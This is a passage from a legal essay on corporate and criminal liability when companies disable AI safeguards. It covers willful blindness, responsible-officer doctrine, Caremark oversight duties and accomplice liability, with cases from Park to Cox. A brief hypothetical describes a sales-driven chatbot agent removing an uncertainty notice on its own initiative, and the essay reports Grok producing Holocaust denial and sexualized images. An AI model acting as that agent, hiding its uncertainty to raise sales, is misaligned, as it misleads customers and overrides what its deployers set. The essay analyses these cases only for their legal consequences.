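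The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with that argument, so the bill was largely preventive. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that courts might read it to exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The committee answered that plaintiffs would still have to prove every part of their claims and that defendants could still offer relevant evidence. Amendments in September 2025 clarified the point, and under the final text, a defendant can raise any other affirmative defense, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and present evidence that another person or company was at fault.

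The retailer therefore can't escape liability by arguing that its agent removed the notice on its own initiative. It can still argue that the customer would have ignored the notice, or that the developer supplied a defective model. It can also argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, which revives part of the autonomy argument. That would be a weak argument here, because an agent that can change the chat window and has instructions to raise sales may well remove something that lowers them.

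AB 316 applies only to civil suits and doesn't establish what anyone knew. A California prosecutor would still have to prove the state of mind the crime requires.

### Relying on the developer

The retailer's best excuse may be that the developer told it the model was safe. In a criminal case that requires knowledge, this is a good defense if the retailer's managers honestly believed the developer. They would be like the fryer exporter in the version where he told his lawyer everything and believed the lawyer's opinion. Even a foolish belief counts if it was honest, though jurors may doubt that anyone held it.

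In a negligence case, the reliance also has to be reasonable. A brochure that calls the model "safe and reliable" does little to justify it. A report that the developer tested this version on 5,000 questions about camping equipment does much more, as long as the retailer has no reason to doubt the report. The retailer has such a reason once nine customers have complained about dangerous heater advice.

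A company that changes the settings can lose the excuse even if no one complains, because a test result describes the system the developer tested. Suppose the developer found that, with the notice switched on, 1% of heater answers were both wrong and unmarked. If the retailer removes the notice, that figure no longer describes what customers see. Telling the model to always give an answer can matter even more, as it did for GPT-5-mini.

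The retailer can still rely on the report after changing a setting that the developer's claim didn't depend on, such as the color of the chat window. Developers could make it much clearer which settings their claims depend on by listing the ones they used in their tests. A retailer that read such a list and then changed something on it would have trouble claiming that it still trusted the old results. EU law can treat a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system as its provider.

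But losing the excuse doesn't prove knowledge. A manager who removed the notice because she thought it was clutter may have been careless, but she didn't believe the heater answers were probably wrong. Her position would be worse if the developer had warned her that most doubtful answers were wrong and offered to test the new settings for free, and she had declined because she didn't want to see the results.

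She might instead ask the developer for a letter confirming that its model is safe, without mentioning that the notice is off. Pentalpha did much the same with its patent lawyer.

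## Officers and directors who leave safety to others

The retailer's chief executive and directors may never have heard of the notice that the manager removed, because they hired other people to look after the chatbot. They can't be found willfully blind unless they at least suspected that the chatbot's answers were wrong. American law has two other ways to hold officers and directors responsible, one from criminal law on food and drugs and the other from company law.

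### Rodents in the warehouse

Buffalo Pharmacal Company bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and shipped them across state lines. Prosecutors charged the company and its president, Dotterweich, with shipping adulterated and misbranded drugs. The jury couldn't agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich, although nobody claimed that he knew about the adulterated drugs. Five justices of the U.S. Supreme Court upheld his conviction in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that the statute put the risk on an otherwise innocent person "standing in responsible relation to a public danger". He reasoned that somebody had to bear the hardship, and that people in the drug business at least had "the opportunity of informing themselves", while their customers were helpless.

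The statute did make one exception to liability, for a shipper that had received the goods in good faith and had a signed guaranty from its supplier that they were not adulterated or misbranded. A retailer that relies on an AI developer's brochure has no comparable protection.

Lawyers call the rule from this case the responsible corporate officer doctrine. The U.S. Supreme Court applied it to a much larger business in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 stores and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 its inspectors spent 12 days in the Baltimore warehouse and found mouse droppings beside bales of lime Jello, one of which had a hole gnawed in it. The agency wrote to Park again. When inspectors returned in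 March 1972, the warehouse was cleaner, but they still found food that rodents had contaminated.

Acme pleaded guilty, but Park went to trial and testified that he left sanitation to "dependable subordinates". The jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $50 on each of five counts.

The Supreme Court upheld the conviction. Prosecutors had to prove the violation, and also that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct it and that he failed to do so. They didn't have to prove that he knew about it or took part in it. A job title alone isn't enough, though three dissenting justices thought the trial judge's instructions had left jurors free to decide for themselves what "responsibility" meant.

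An officer can defend himself by claiming he was "powerless" to prevent or correct the violation, because the statute doesn't demand what is "objectively impossible". He has to offer some evidence of this, and prosecutors must then prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he did have the power. The defense is narrow. The majority noted that even if nobody could control daily conditions in 874 stores, Park might still have been able to deal with basic sanitation in 16 warehouses.

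Delegating the work didn't make Park powerless either. The 1970 letter about Philadelphia weakened his defense because mostly the same people handled sanitation in both cities, so it gave him notice that he couldn't rely on them.

### Prison for contaminated eggs

Jack DeCoster and his son Peter, unlike Dotterweich and Park, were sentenced to prison, and the Eighth Circuit upheld their sentences in *United States v. DeCoster* (2016). Jack owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and Peter was its chief operating officer. Federal health officials estimated that 56,000 Americans fell ill with salmonella in 2010 after eating contaminated eggs, and investigators traced the outbreak to Quality Egg. FDA inspectors found live rodents in the laying areas and manure piled to the rafters.

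Both men pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor, and each received three months in prison and a $100,000 fine. Their plea agreements stated that they hadn't known the eggs were contaminated, and prosecutors conceded that they had found nobody at the company who knew.

But the DeCosters had a strong reason to check, because tests of the hens and barns had come back positive increasingly often since 2006. The company tested its eggs only once before July 2010, when a new federal rule took effect. That test, in April 2009, followed an outbreak at a restaurant the company supplied, and it was negative. A prosecutor could have argued that the DeCosters were willfully blind, but the responsible officer doctrine made that unnecessary, and the negative result would have helped them deny that they thought contamination was highly probable.

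The three appeals judges disagreed about what the doctrine requires. Judge Diana Murphy wrote that a conviction didn't depend on knowledge, and also found that the DeCosters had been negligent. Judge Raymond Gruender agreed to uphold the sentences only because the DeCosters had been negligent, which he read *Park* as requiring. Judge Arlen Beam dissented, arguing that the Constitution didn't allow prison for people without a guilty mind. The full court declined to rehear the case, though three judges voted to rehear it, according to the law firm Katten's *DeCoster Rehearing Denied*.

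This disagreement helps explain why courts keep the doctrine to certain public welfare statutes. Murphy accepted an exception to the usual presumption that a crime requires a guilty mind where the penalty is "relatively small", the conviction doesn't gravely damage a person's reputation, and Congress intended the result. A misdemeanor with a maximum of one year in prison met that standard. She contrasted it with a felony carrying up to two years, which another appeals court had found too severe. A legislature therefore can't safely attach long prison terms to this kind of liability.

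Frankfurter's reasoning fits the chatbot fairly well, because a customer in a van can't inspect a language model any more than a shopper can inspect an egg for salmonella. But prosecutors need a statute that makes the bad product a crime whether or not anybody knew about it. The invented statute requires knowledge, so the retailer's chief executive isn't guilty just because she had authority over the chatbot. (The English senior-manager rule runs in the opposite direction, from a manager's offense to the company's.)

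The doctrine can already apply when a company uses AI to keep food safe. Suppose Acme had used AI cameras to detect rodents, and a warehouse manager turned off the alerts because they delayed shipments. If rodents then contaminated the food, Acme's president would be in much the same position as Park, even if he had never heard of the alerts.

### The duty of oversight

Most directors and officers have little to fear from the food and drug statute, but they also owe duties to their company. Delaware's rules matter most because many large American companies are incorporated there. Under *In re Caremark* (1996), directors must make a good-faith effort to set up and monitor a system for overseeing serious legal and compliance risks. A shareholder can enforce this duty through a derivative suit, a lawsuit on the company's behalf. *Duty of Oversight* (2026) quotes the *Caremark* judge, who called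 the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), which arose from a bank's failure to file suspicious activity reports, the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that directors can breach their duty of oversight by failing to set up any reporting system or by consciously ignoring the problems their system reveals.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned the first kind of failure. Listeria in Blue Bell Creameries ice cream killed three people in 2015. A shareholder sued, and the Delaware Supreme Court let the case continue because the complaint supported an inference that the board "failed to implement any system" to monitor food safety (Pusey, 2019, *Stockholder Suit Against Blue Bell Revived*). Food safety was the "most central consumer safety and legal compliance issue" for such a company (quoted in Spivey, Phillips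 and Pryor, 2019, *The Blue Bell ice cream listeria outbreak and its fallout*).

Testimony at the trial in early 2026 described something close to willful blindness. A vice president said that Blue Bell had found possible listeria in its products in 2011, but that its chief executive at the time stopped further testing and sent the products out for sale, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026). If that is accurate, stopping the tests was a deliberate action, and a prosecutor would have to prove only that the chief executive thought contamination was highly probable. After the trial ended in March, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) still predicted that the directors would probably win, because bad faith is hard to prove.

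After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, shareholders sued the company's directors. They alleged that the board had no system for monitoring aircraft safety and then failed to treat the first crash as a warning. In 2021 Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears most such suits, let the claims proceed, and the parties settled that year.

In a 2023 decision about McDonald's, the same court extended the duty to officers. It declined to dismiss a claim that the company's former head of human resources had ignored warnings about sexual harassment. An officer is much more likely than a director to hear that somebody has removed an AI safeguard. The retailer's head of customer service could face an oversight claim even if the board had never discussed the chatbot.

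### Bad faith and willful blindness

Courts distinguish a director's conscious disregard of warning signs from willful blindness, though the two sound alike. The two-part test for willful blindness concerns a particular fact, such as whether an answer about a heater was false, while an oversight claim concerns the director's own duty. Directors act in bad faith if they *know* they aren't doing their job, and even gross negligence is not enough to show bad faith, as the law firm's memo in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (2026) explains.

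A board that knowingly sets up no reporting system can therefore breach its duty without suspecting anything in particular. Such a board isn't willfully blind, and neither are the managers in Sarch's example who separated two teams. Directors who read an alarming report and do nothing are also hard to call willfully blind, since they haven't avoided any information, but they may have breached the duty of oversight.

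| Claim | State of mind | Who brings it | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crime of knowledge, proved by willful blindness | Believing a fact highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirmation | A prosecutor | The government, through fines |
| Responsible corporate officer | Not knowledge; negligence, on some judges' reading | A prosecutor | The government, through fines |
| Breach of the duty of oversight | Bad faith | Usually a shareholder, for the company | The company |

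In the last row, if shareholders of the camping retailer won an oversight suit, its directors would have to pay the retailer, even though it had made money by removing the notice. The poisoned customer would get nothing from that suit. The directors might not pay much themselves, because insurers have often funded settlements of such claims (Bloomberg Law, *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage*, 2026).

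Few oversight claims survive a motion to dismiss, although Delaware judges seemed more receptive for several years after *Marchand*. In September 2025 the Court of Chancery let the administrator of Teligent's bankruptcy plan proceed with claims against the company's former directors and officers. An article about the decision was titled *Rare Del. Oversight Ruling Sends Governance Wake-Up Call* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2025). The court also allowed claims that directors and officers of eXp World Holdings, a real estate company, had failed to respond in good faith to signs of sexual misconduct, according to Akin Gump's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026). Law firms tend to write about the claims that survive, so these examples are weak evidence of how often claims do.

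### Lawful business risks

In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX over Oregon because workers had removed its bolts during a repair and never put them back. Shareholders sued Boeing's directors again, arguing that the board had ignored dozens of warnings. In August 2026 Judge Morgan Zurn, who had let the earlier case proceed, dismissed the new one.

Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026) describe Zurn's reasons for dismissing the claim in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*. Ninety-five pages of the complaint covered routine reports to the board, which mostly showed directors doing their job. Some of the supposed warnings had nothing to do with door plugs, and the board had agreed to slow production to improve quality. Zurn also distinguished business risks, which directors may weigh and accept, from clear legal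 obligations, which they must obey.

The distinction makes sense because almost every profitable decision carries some risk, and risks look more obvious after an accident than they did before. If directors had to pay whenever a risk turned out badly, they would avoid many risks that shareholders want them to take. Shareholders can vote out directors who judge risks poorly, but they haven't agreed to let directors break the law.

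This is a serious obstacle to oversight claims about AI safeguards. U.S. Bank's directors could not have defended capped alerts as a mere budget choice, because the Bank Secrecy Act required adequate monitoring. No law required the retailer to display "I am not sure about this." Its board could lawfully remove the notice and accept more complaints in return for more sales, even if doing so was foolish. That would change if removing the notice deceived customers in a way that broke consumer law, and the directors knew it.

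### Oversight suits about AI

*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that, as of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk. On November 11, 2026, an Alphabet shareholder sued 13 of the company's directors and officers, including chief executive Sundar Pichai, in federal court in California over the data behind Google's AI models. Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026) reports that the complaint accuses them of "an unlawful business strategy" of training on pirated works and collecting people's voiceprints without consent. The complaint cites earlier lawsuits against Google as proof that they had notice of the legal risk. The shareholder wants damages for Alphabet and better oversight of copyright and biometric privacy compliance. The defendants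 had not responded when Bot Mutiny published its account two days after the filing, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

Apple's directors and executives face a similar derivative suit over copyrighted training material, according to Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*. Both suits allege that the companies' leaders knowingly chose an illegal strategy, though neither is about a disabled safeguard. If the shareholders can prove that allegation, they avoid the business-risk problem. Law professor Robert Rhee, in an October 2026 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, classed knowing violations of law and failures of oversight as separate forms of bad faith.

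### Two boards

Suppose the retailer's board receives no reports on AI safety, as seems to be common. Lawyers at Alston & Bird estimate in Law360's *How Boards Can Shrink The AI Governance Gap* that most companies have adopted AI without building structures to oversee it. *Marchand* doesn't make all of those boards liable. Blue Bell's whole business was food, whereas the retailer sells tents and stoves with help from a chatbot. If its board gets regular reports on product safety that happen to omit the chatbot, a court would probably see a gap in a reporting system rather than the absence of one.

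A company that sells only AI models is much closer to Blue Bell. If its directors had no safety committee and never put model safety on their agenda, they could not defend themselves by saying that nobody had told them about a removed safeguard, because the lack of reports would be the basis of the claim. A shareholder would still have to show bad faith, and would have a stronger case if a statute required the company to manage the risk.

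Suppose the retailer's board does get a report. One line on page 60 mentions that the chat window no longer shows the notice and that sales are up 3%. Directors who read this and move on have not ignored a clear warning. But if the report also states that 60% of the marked heater answers were wrong and that nine customers have complained, the directors have a specific warning about the harm that later occurs, unlike most of the warnings in the second Boeing case.

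The directors may still have a defense if they discussed the report and honestly accepted a manager's assurance that staff were checking every heater answer, even if the assurance was false. If the minutes show that they understood the danger, had no such assurance and left the notice off because restoring it would reduce sales, a shareholder could argue that they consciously disregarded their duty. The directors would reply that they were taking a business risk, but that reply would be much weaker if the dangerous advice broke a safety or consumer law.

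If a statute like the one in *Park* covered the chatbot, the same report would count against the chief executive as the Philadelphia letter counted against Park. She would have the authority to restore the notice and know that she couldn't rely on the people running the chatbot. An outside director, who can't give staff orders on their own authority, would have a stronger argument that they were powerless.

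A board with no reporting system risks the first kind of oversight claim, and one that receives a specific warning risks the second. A cynical board might therefore conclude that regular but uninformative reports are safest. To defeat that strategy, a shareholder would need evidence that the directors wanted the reports kept vague, such as a message from the chair asking staff to leave out error rates.

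## When a user causes the harm

A wrong answer harmed the customer in the van, but a chatbot can also give an accurate answer to someone who uses it to commit a crime. Suppose the retailer's chatbot has a rule against answering questions about bypassing the safety shutoff on a gas heater. Almost everyone who asks wants to fix a broken heater, so the refusals cost the retailer sales, and it removes the rule. A man then asks how to bypass the shutoff, gets an accurate answer and uses it to kill his business partner with a heater in a tent.

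The man is guilty of murder. To convict the retailer too, a prosecutor would turn to secondary liability, which is liability for helping or encouraging someone else's wrong. The usual criminal form is aiding and abetting, which generally requires an intent that the crime succeed. Willful blindness can substitute for an accomplice's knowledge but not for that intent, as in the Canadian case of *Briscoe*.

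### Knowing about a crime and wanting it

In *United States v. Peoni* (1938), a federal appeals court held that knowing a crime might follow is not enough to make someone an accomplice to it. Peoni sold counterfeit bills to a man named Regno, who sold them to a third man. Peoni knew that Regno might pass the bills on, but didn't care whether he did. The court overturned Peoni's conviction for helping the third man possess them. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an accomplice must take part in a crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about".

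Sometimes knowing about a crime is enough to prove that a helper wanted it to succeed. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a person who actively takes part in a crime, knowing in advance what it involves, intends it. A getaway driver who knew the plan can't avoid liability by claiming he hoped the robbery would fail. But the Court left open the case of a gun-store owner who sells to a criminal, knowing but not caring how he will use the gun. A company that sells an AI model to the public is usually more like the store owner than the driver.

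Legislators can require less than knowledge. New York's criminal facilitation statute covers someone who provides the means for a crime while "believing it probable" that they are helping a person who intends to commit one. A prosecutor using that statute would have little need to prove willful blindness, though the basic offense is only a misdemeanor.

### Twitter, Smith & Wesson and Cox

In 2017 a gunman acting for ISIS killed Nawras Alassaf and 38 other people in an Istanbul nightclub. Alassaf's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under the Antiterrorism Act, which allows claims against anyone who aids and abets an act of international terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". According to Justia's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the family alleged that the companies had knowingly let ISIS recruit and raise money on their platforms for years, and that their algorithms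 had recommended ISIS videos.

The Supreme Court agreed that the complaint adequately alleged the companies knew they were playing some role in ISIS's operations. It still unanimously rejected the claim, because the family had to show "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the attack itself. The algorithms matched any content with any user likely to watch it, and nobody alleged that ISIS had received special treatment. The justices wrote that the companies "at most allegedly stood back and watched", in a passage reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The "Just Like Everyone Else" Test*.

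Under the decision, the weaker the help, the stronger the evidence of a guilty mind must be. In *Halberstam v. Welch*, an appeals court decision that Congress had told courts to follow, a burglar's companion gave strong help, keeping his accounts and handling his correspondence for years while he lived off stolen goods. The court held her liable when he killed a man during a burglary, although nobody showed that she knew about that burglary. The justices also left room for claims against a company that provides an ordinary service in an unusual way, sells especially dangerous goods, or deliberately promotes a terrorist group's content.

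Two years later the court applied similar reasoning to gun manufacturers. The federal Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act protects them from most lawsuits over other people's crimes, but not if they knowingly violate a law on the sale or marketing of guns. Mexico sued seven American manufacturers for aiding dealers who sold guns illegally to cartel traffickers. According to the Congressional Research Service, an appeals court let the suit proceed, but in June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected it in *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*.

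Justice Elena Kagan had "little doubt" that some gun dealers broke the law and that the manufacturers knew it. But according to the extracts from her opinion in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025), a merchant isn't liable for customers' crimes merely because he knows that "in some fraction of cases misuse will occur". Under her opinion, such statistical knowledge isn't enough for aiding and abetting, even if a court would accept it as knowledge. The manufacturers also sold through independent distributors, and Mexico hadn't identified the dealers who broke the law.

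Mexico also complained that the manufacturers hadn't made guns with serial numbers that criminals couldn't remove. Federal law didn't require such numbers, and Kagan held that omitting them didn't show that the manufacturers had joined with lawbreakers. An AI company could make the same argument about a filter it never built. But Kagan noted that aiding and abetting usually requires an act rather than a failure to act, and a company that removes a filter it built has at least acted.

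*Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, decided on March 25, 2026, involved much more specific knowledge. Sony and other copyright owners hired MarkMonitor to find people sharing music illegally. Over about two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox, an internet provider, 163,148 notices identifying those people's connections, according to Snell & Wilmer's *Knowledge Is Not Complicity* (2026). Cox had a 13-step policy that began with polite requests and ended with closing the account. Ochoa reports in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that Cox closed only 32 accounts for repeated infringement in that period, or one for about every 5,100 notices. Cox disconnected hundreds of thousands of subscribers for not paying their bills.

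A jury awarded the copyright owners $1 billion. An appeals court ordered a new trial on damages but upheld the finding that Cox had contributed to the infringement, citing evidence that Cox had kept known infringers connected to avoid losing revenue. The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a service provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended people to use the service that way. A copyright owner can prove this only by showing that the provider induced the infringement by actively encouraging it, or that it sold a service "tailored to" infringement, meaning one with no substantial lawful use. Cox had not induced infringement, and its service had substantial lawful uses.

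Willful blindness therefore makes almost no difference to liability in such a case, because if a company with thousands of notices isn't liable, one that threw the notices away unopened isn't either.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had needlessly closed off other theories of liability, including aiding and abetting. She would have let courts infer intent when a company was substantially certain that a particular user would infringe. Cox lacked that certainty because a notice identified only an internet connection, and Cox couldn't tell who in a household, dormitory or hospital had used it. An AI company would fare worse under her approach, because it often has the account holder's name and a transcript of what they wrote.

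### How far the three decisions carry

*Taamneh* concerns a terrorism statute, *Smith & Wesson* concerns an exception to a statute that protects gun companies, and *Cox* concerns copyright law. Akerman's *Social Media Companies Not Liable for Aiding and Abetting ISIS* notes that Jackson wrote separately in *Taamneh* to call the decision "narrow in important respects". None of the three cases decided whether a company had committed a crime.

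But the reasoning in *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson* comes from general principles of aiding and abetting, many of them from criminal cases, so a federal judge would take it seriously in a prosecution. In a passage that the law firm Rieders Travis quotes, the *Taamneh* opinion describes the civil and criminal rules as roughly similar, though not identical. *Cox* is a weaker guide outside copyright. Ochoa points out that its rule conflicts with the Supreme Court's test for trademarks, which makes a supplier liable if it keeps supplying someone it "knows or has reason to know" is infringing. A willfully blind supplier would be liable under that test.

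Two facts also distinguish those companies from one that runs a chatbot. The first is that the social media platforms carried other people's words, while a language model writes a new answer to the user's question. That makes the help more direct, although it doesn't prove that anyone at the company wanted a crime. The second is the continuing relationship with the customer, which Ochoa thinks the *Cox* majority overlooked. Unlike a company that sells video recorders, a service provider can learn what a customer is doing and decide whether to keep serving him.

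The *Taamneh* family might have had a better case if a separate legal duty had required the platforms to remove ISIS's posts, but the justices said even such a duty wouldn't turn distant inaction into knowing and substantial help. If a statute required an AI company to keep a safeguard, removing it would therefore violate the statute, but wouldn't necessarily make the company an accomplice to what a user did next.

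### What turns knowledge into purpose

*Smith & Wesson* contrasts the gun manufacturers with the mail-order pharmacy in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943). The pharmacy sold a small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine as an average doctor needed (no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year). It gave him discounts on his biggest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, even after federal officials warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a supplier. The Supreme Court upheld its conviction for conspiracy.

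A California appeals court tried to turn this reasoning into a general rule in *People v. Lauria* (1967). Lauria ran a telephone answering service and knew that some of his customers were prostitutes. The court held that a jury could infer a supplier's intent from his knowledge if he charged criminals inflated prices, if his goods or services had no legitimate use, or if criminals bought far more than lawful customers would. None of these applied to Lauria, so he wasn't a conspirator. But the judges suggested that knowledge alone might be enough if the crime was a serious felony, such as a kidnapper's demand for ransom. Under that view, an AI company that knowingly helped a murderer would be more likely to be liable than one that knowingly helped with a minor offense. The judges spoke of "positive knowledge", however, which may exclude willful blindness.

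The website Backpage earned about $500 million from advertisements, mostly for prostitution. Its chief executive, Carl Ferrer, pleaded guilty in 2018 and admitted that Backpage had removed words and pictures that made the prostitution obvious, then published the edited advertisements. U.S. Senate investigators had found that an automatic filter deleted words suggesting the person advertised was a child. Prosecutors presented evidence that the company had offered sex workers free advertisements to win their business. In 2023 a jury convicted two other executives, Scott Spear and John Brunst, of conspiring to facilitate prostitution and of money laundering. It convicted a founder, Michael Lacey, on one money-laundering count and acquitted two employees of all charges.

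Backpage's filter, which looked like a safeguard, removed the evidence of what the customer was selling and let the sale go ahead. An AI company would be in similar legal trouble if it trained its model to rewrite a user's criminal request in innocent language so that a payment processor wouldn't object.

The prosecution of FedEx over its deliveries for online pharmacies shows how a similar case can fail. According to the 2014 indictment, couriers had reported that customers stopped their trucks to demand packages, and that packages were being delivered to parking lots and vacant houses. The indictment also said that FedEx had adopted a special credit policy for online pharmacies because the authorities kept shutting the pharmacies down before they paid FedEx. FedEx replied that it had repeatedly asked the government for a list of illegal pharmacies so that it could stop serving them, but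 had never received one.

The trial began in June 2016, and prosecutors dropped all the charges within a week. Judge Charles Breyer said FedEx was "factually innocent" and had lacked criminal intent. The credit policy suggests somebody at FedEx had a good idea what kind of customers these were. But protecting itself from bad debts isn't the same as promoting drug sales, and by asking for a list, FedEx was seeking knowledge rather than avoiding it. Backpage helped its customers sell something illegal and hide it, while FedEx carried its customers' packages on roughly the terms it offered everyone.

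### The Justice Department on neutral tools

On August 21, 2025, the Justice Department's Matthew Galeotti said that "developers of neutral tools, with no criminal intent" should not be held responsible for other people's misuse of them. *DOJ Official Addresses DeFi Platform Developer Liability Under Money Transmission Statute* (Fallon, McNeily and colleagues, 2025) explains that he was speaking about cryptocurrency. The department would stop charging developers of decentralized trading platforms with running unlicensed money-transmission businesses. About two weeks earlier, a jury had convicted Roman Storm, a developer of the cryptocurrency service Tornado Cash, of conspiring to run such a business.

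WilmerHale's *DOJ Signals Approach to Digital Assets* (2025) suggested that the Justice Department's speech might signal narrower enforcement, while Bitcoin Magazine's *Curb Your Enthusiasm* argued that it changed very little. Bitcoin Magazine has the better argument on aiding and abetting, because a developer with no criminal intent usually wasn't guilty even before the speech. The speech also didn't explain when a tool stops being neutral, and as a statement of federal policy it doesn't bind state prosecutors.

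### Removing a safeguard from a general tool

The most useful precedent on missing safeguards is *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer v. Grokster* (2005). Grokster and another company, StreamCast, distributed software that people used mainly to copy music illegally. As Ochoa describes, the Supreme Court relied on three kinds of evidence that the companies intended this use. They had tried to attract former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that had shut down after losing in court. Neither had tried to develop a filter. Their advertising income also grew as people used the software more. The justices cautioned that the missing filters would not have been enough without the other evidence.

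Suppose a company's image generator blocks requests to undress people in photographs. A competitor adds the same block, and its users complain on a forum. The first company then removes its own block, announces this on the forum and charges for each image. This is close to *Grokster*, and the announcement matters more than the removal because the company uses it to invite those users to make such images.

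Tailoring is harder to prove. Fenwick's *Knew It But Didn't Stop It* gives the example of a technology whose only purpose is to obtain new commercial movies without permission. An app that does nothing except undress people in photographs might similarly be tailored to wrongdoing. A general image generator without the block still has many lawful uses, such as drawing birthday cards. Removing one safeguard from a general-purpose model will therefore rarely count as tailoring under *Cox*, however harmful the result. A separate version of the model, stripped of the block and trained on such images, is much more likely to count.

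The same removal can look very different depending on the evidence around it.

| Evidence | Closer to ordinary design | Closer to intending the crime |
|---|---|---|
| What the safeguard blocked | Mostly harmless requests | Hardly anything except crimes |
| Who got the change | Every customer | Customers the company knew were offenders |
| How the company promoted it | "Fewer needless refusals" | Advertising aimed at people who wanted the blocked material |
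| What it did after a specific warning | Investigated or closed the account | Helped the user avoid detection |

The retailer falls in the left column for the first three rows. If its rule blocked 2,000 questions a month and only one came from somebody planning a crime, the retailer had a good reason to drop the rule, even if it realized that such a person would turn up eventually. It might have done better to keep refusing customers who mentioned hurting someone. Dropping the rule for those customers too could be careless or even reckless, but it isn't evidence that the retailer wanted a murder.

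Suppose the retailer also had a monitor that flagged threats, and the man had written that his partner "won't be waking up". A manager who already believed that some customer was planning a killing might turn off the monitor to avoid finding out who. Even if a court treated her as knowing about this man, a prosecutor would still have to prove that she intended to help him. Intent would be much easier to prove against an employee who read the message and then answered the man's follow-up questions, because that employee would be actively taking part with full knowledge, as in *Rosemond*.

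### Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI

Florida prosecutors are examining a version of this problem. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University, and police charged a student who had been using ChatGPT. In April 2026 the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI and subpoenaed its policies and training materials on users who threaten violence and on reporting crimes to the police. Uthmeier said that ChatGPT had advised the student about guns and ammunition, and that prosecutors would have brought murder charges against a person who gave the same advice.

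OpenAI denied that ChatGPT was responsible. It said the chatbot had given factual answers that anyone could find in public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal. It also said it had found the student's account after the shooting and given the information to the police.

Uthmeier's theory relies on a Florida statute under which anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, hires, or otherwise procures" a crime is as guilty as the person who carries it out. "Counsels" describes a chatbot's answers fairly well. But Florida's standard jury instruction also requires "a conscious intent that the criminal act be done". A person who advised the gunman could have had that intent, but a chatbot can't, and it is very unlikely that anyone at OpenAI wanted the shooting.

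The subpoenaed policies could show what OpenAI's staff knew about violent users and what they did about it. If someone had turned off threat monitoring to avoid seeing the results, that would suggest willful blindness to some users' plans, but not knowledge of this student's plans or an intent to help him. Manslaughter by culpable negligence would not require intent, only a reckless disregard for life. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the chatbot's answers helped cause deaths that a gunman chose to inflict, which would be difficult if he could have found the same information with a search engine.

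The investigation was still under way on September 8, when Uthmeier also called for new legislation (Rohrer, 2026, *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida*). On September 29, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) still described criminal charges only as a possibility, though Uthmeier's civil case against OpenAI had been under way since June 1.

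### The French inquiry into Grok

French prosecutors have gone further against X, Elon Musk's social media platform, and his AI company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. Police searched X's Paris office on February 3, 2026. Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the inquiry covered Holocaust denial posted by Grok and sexualized images of women and children that the company had allowed it to create. Prosecutors are also investigating whether X manipulated its algorithms. X has denied wrongdoing and called the inquiry political.

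Musk did not appear for questioning on April 20. On May 7 the prosecutor's office announced that investigating judges had taken over the case, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). The office asked the judges to place Musk, X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies, including X Corp and xAI, under formal investigation. In France this step requires serious or consistent evidence that a suspect took part in an offense, but it isn't a finding of guilt. Noude (2026), in *Elon Musk*, reported in late August that Johanna Brousse, who heads the prosecutor's cybercrime section, was calling in a forthcoming book for Musk to be placed under formal investigation.

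French law makes the mental element easier to prove than American law. Under the French penal code, an accomplice is someone who *knowingly* helps another person prepare or commit an offense. In a 2021 case about the cement company Lafarge's payments to armed groups in Syria, France's highest criminal court held that an accomplice to crimes against humanity must know about the crimes but need not share the aim of committing them. If judges took the same approach to Grok, evidence that managers knew what users were making and kept providing the tool could matter much more than it would under *Smith & Wesson*. Prosecutors would still have to connect that knowledge to particular offenses.

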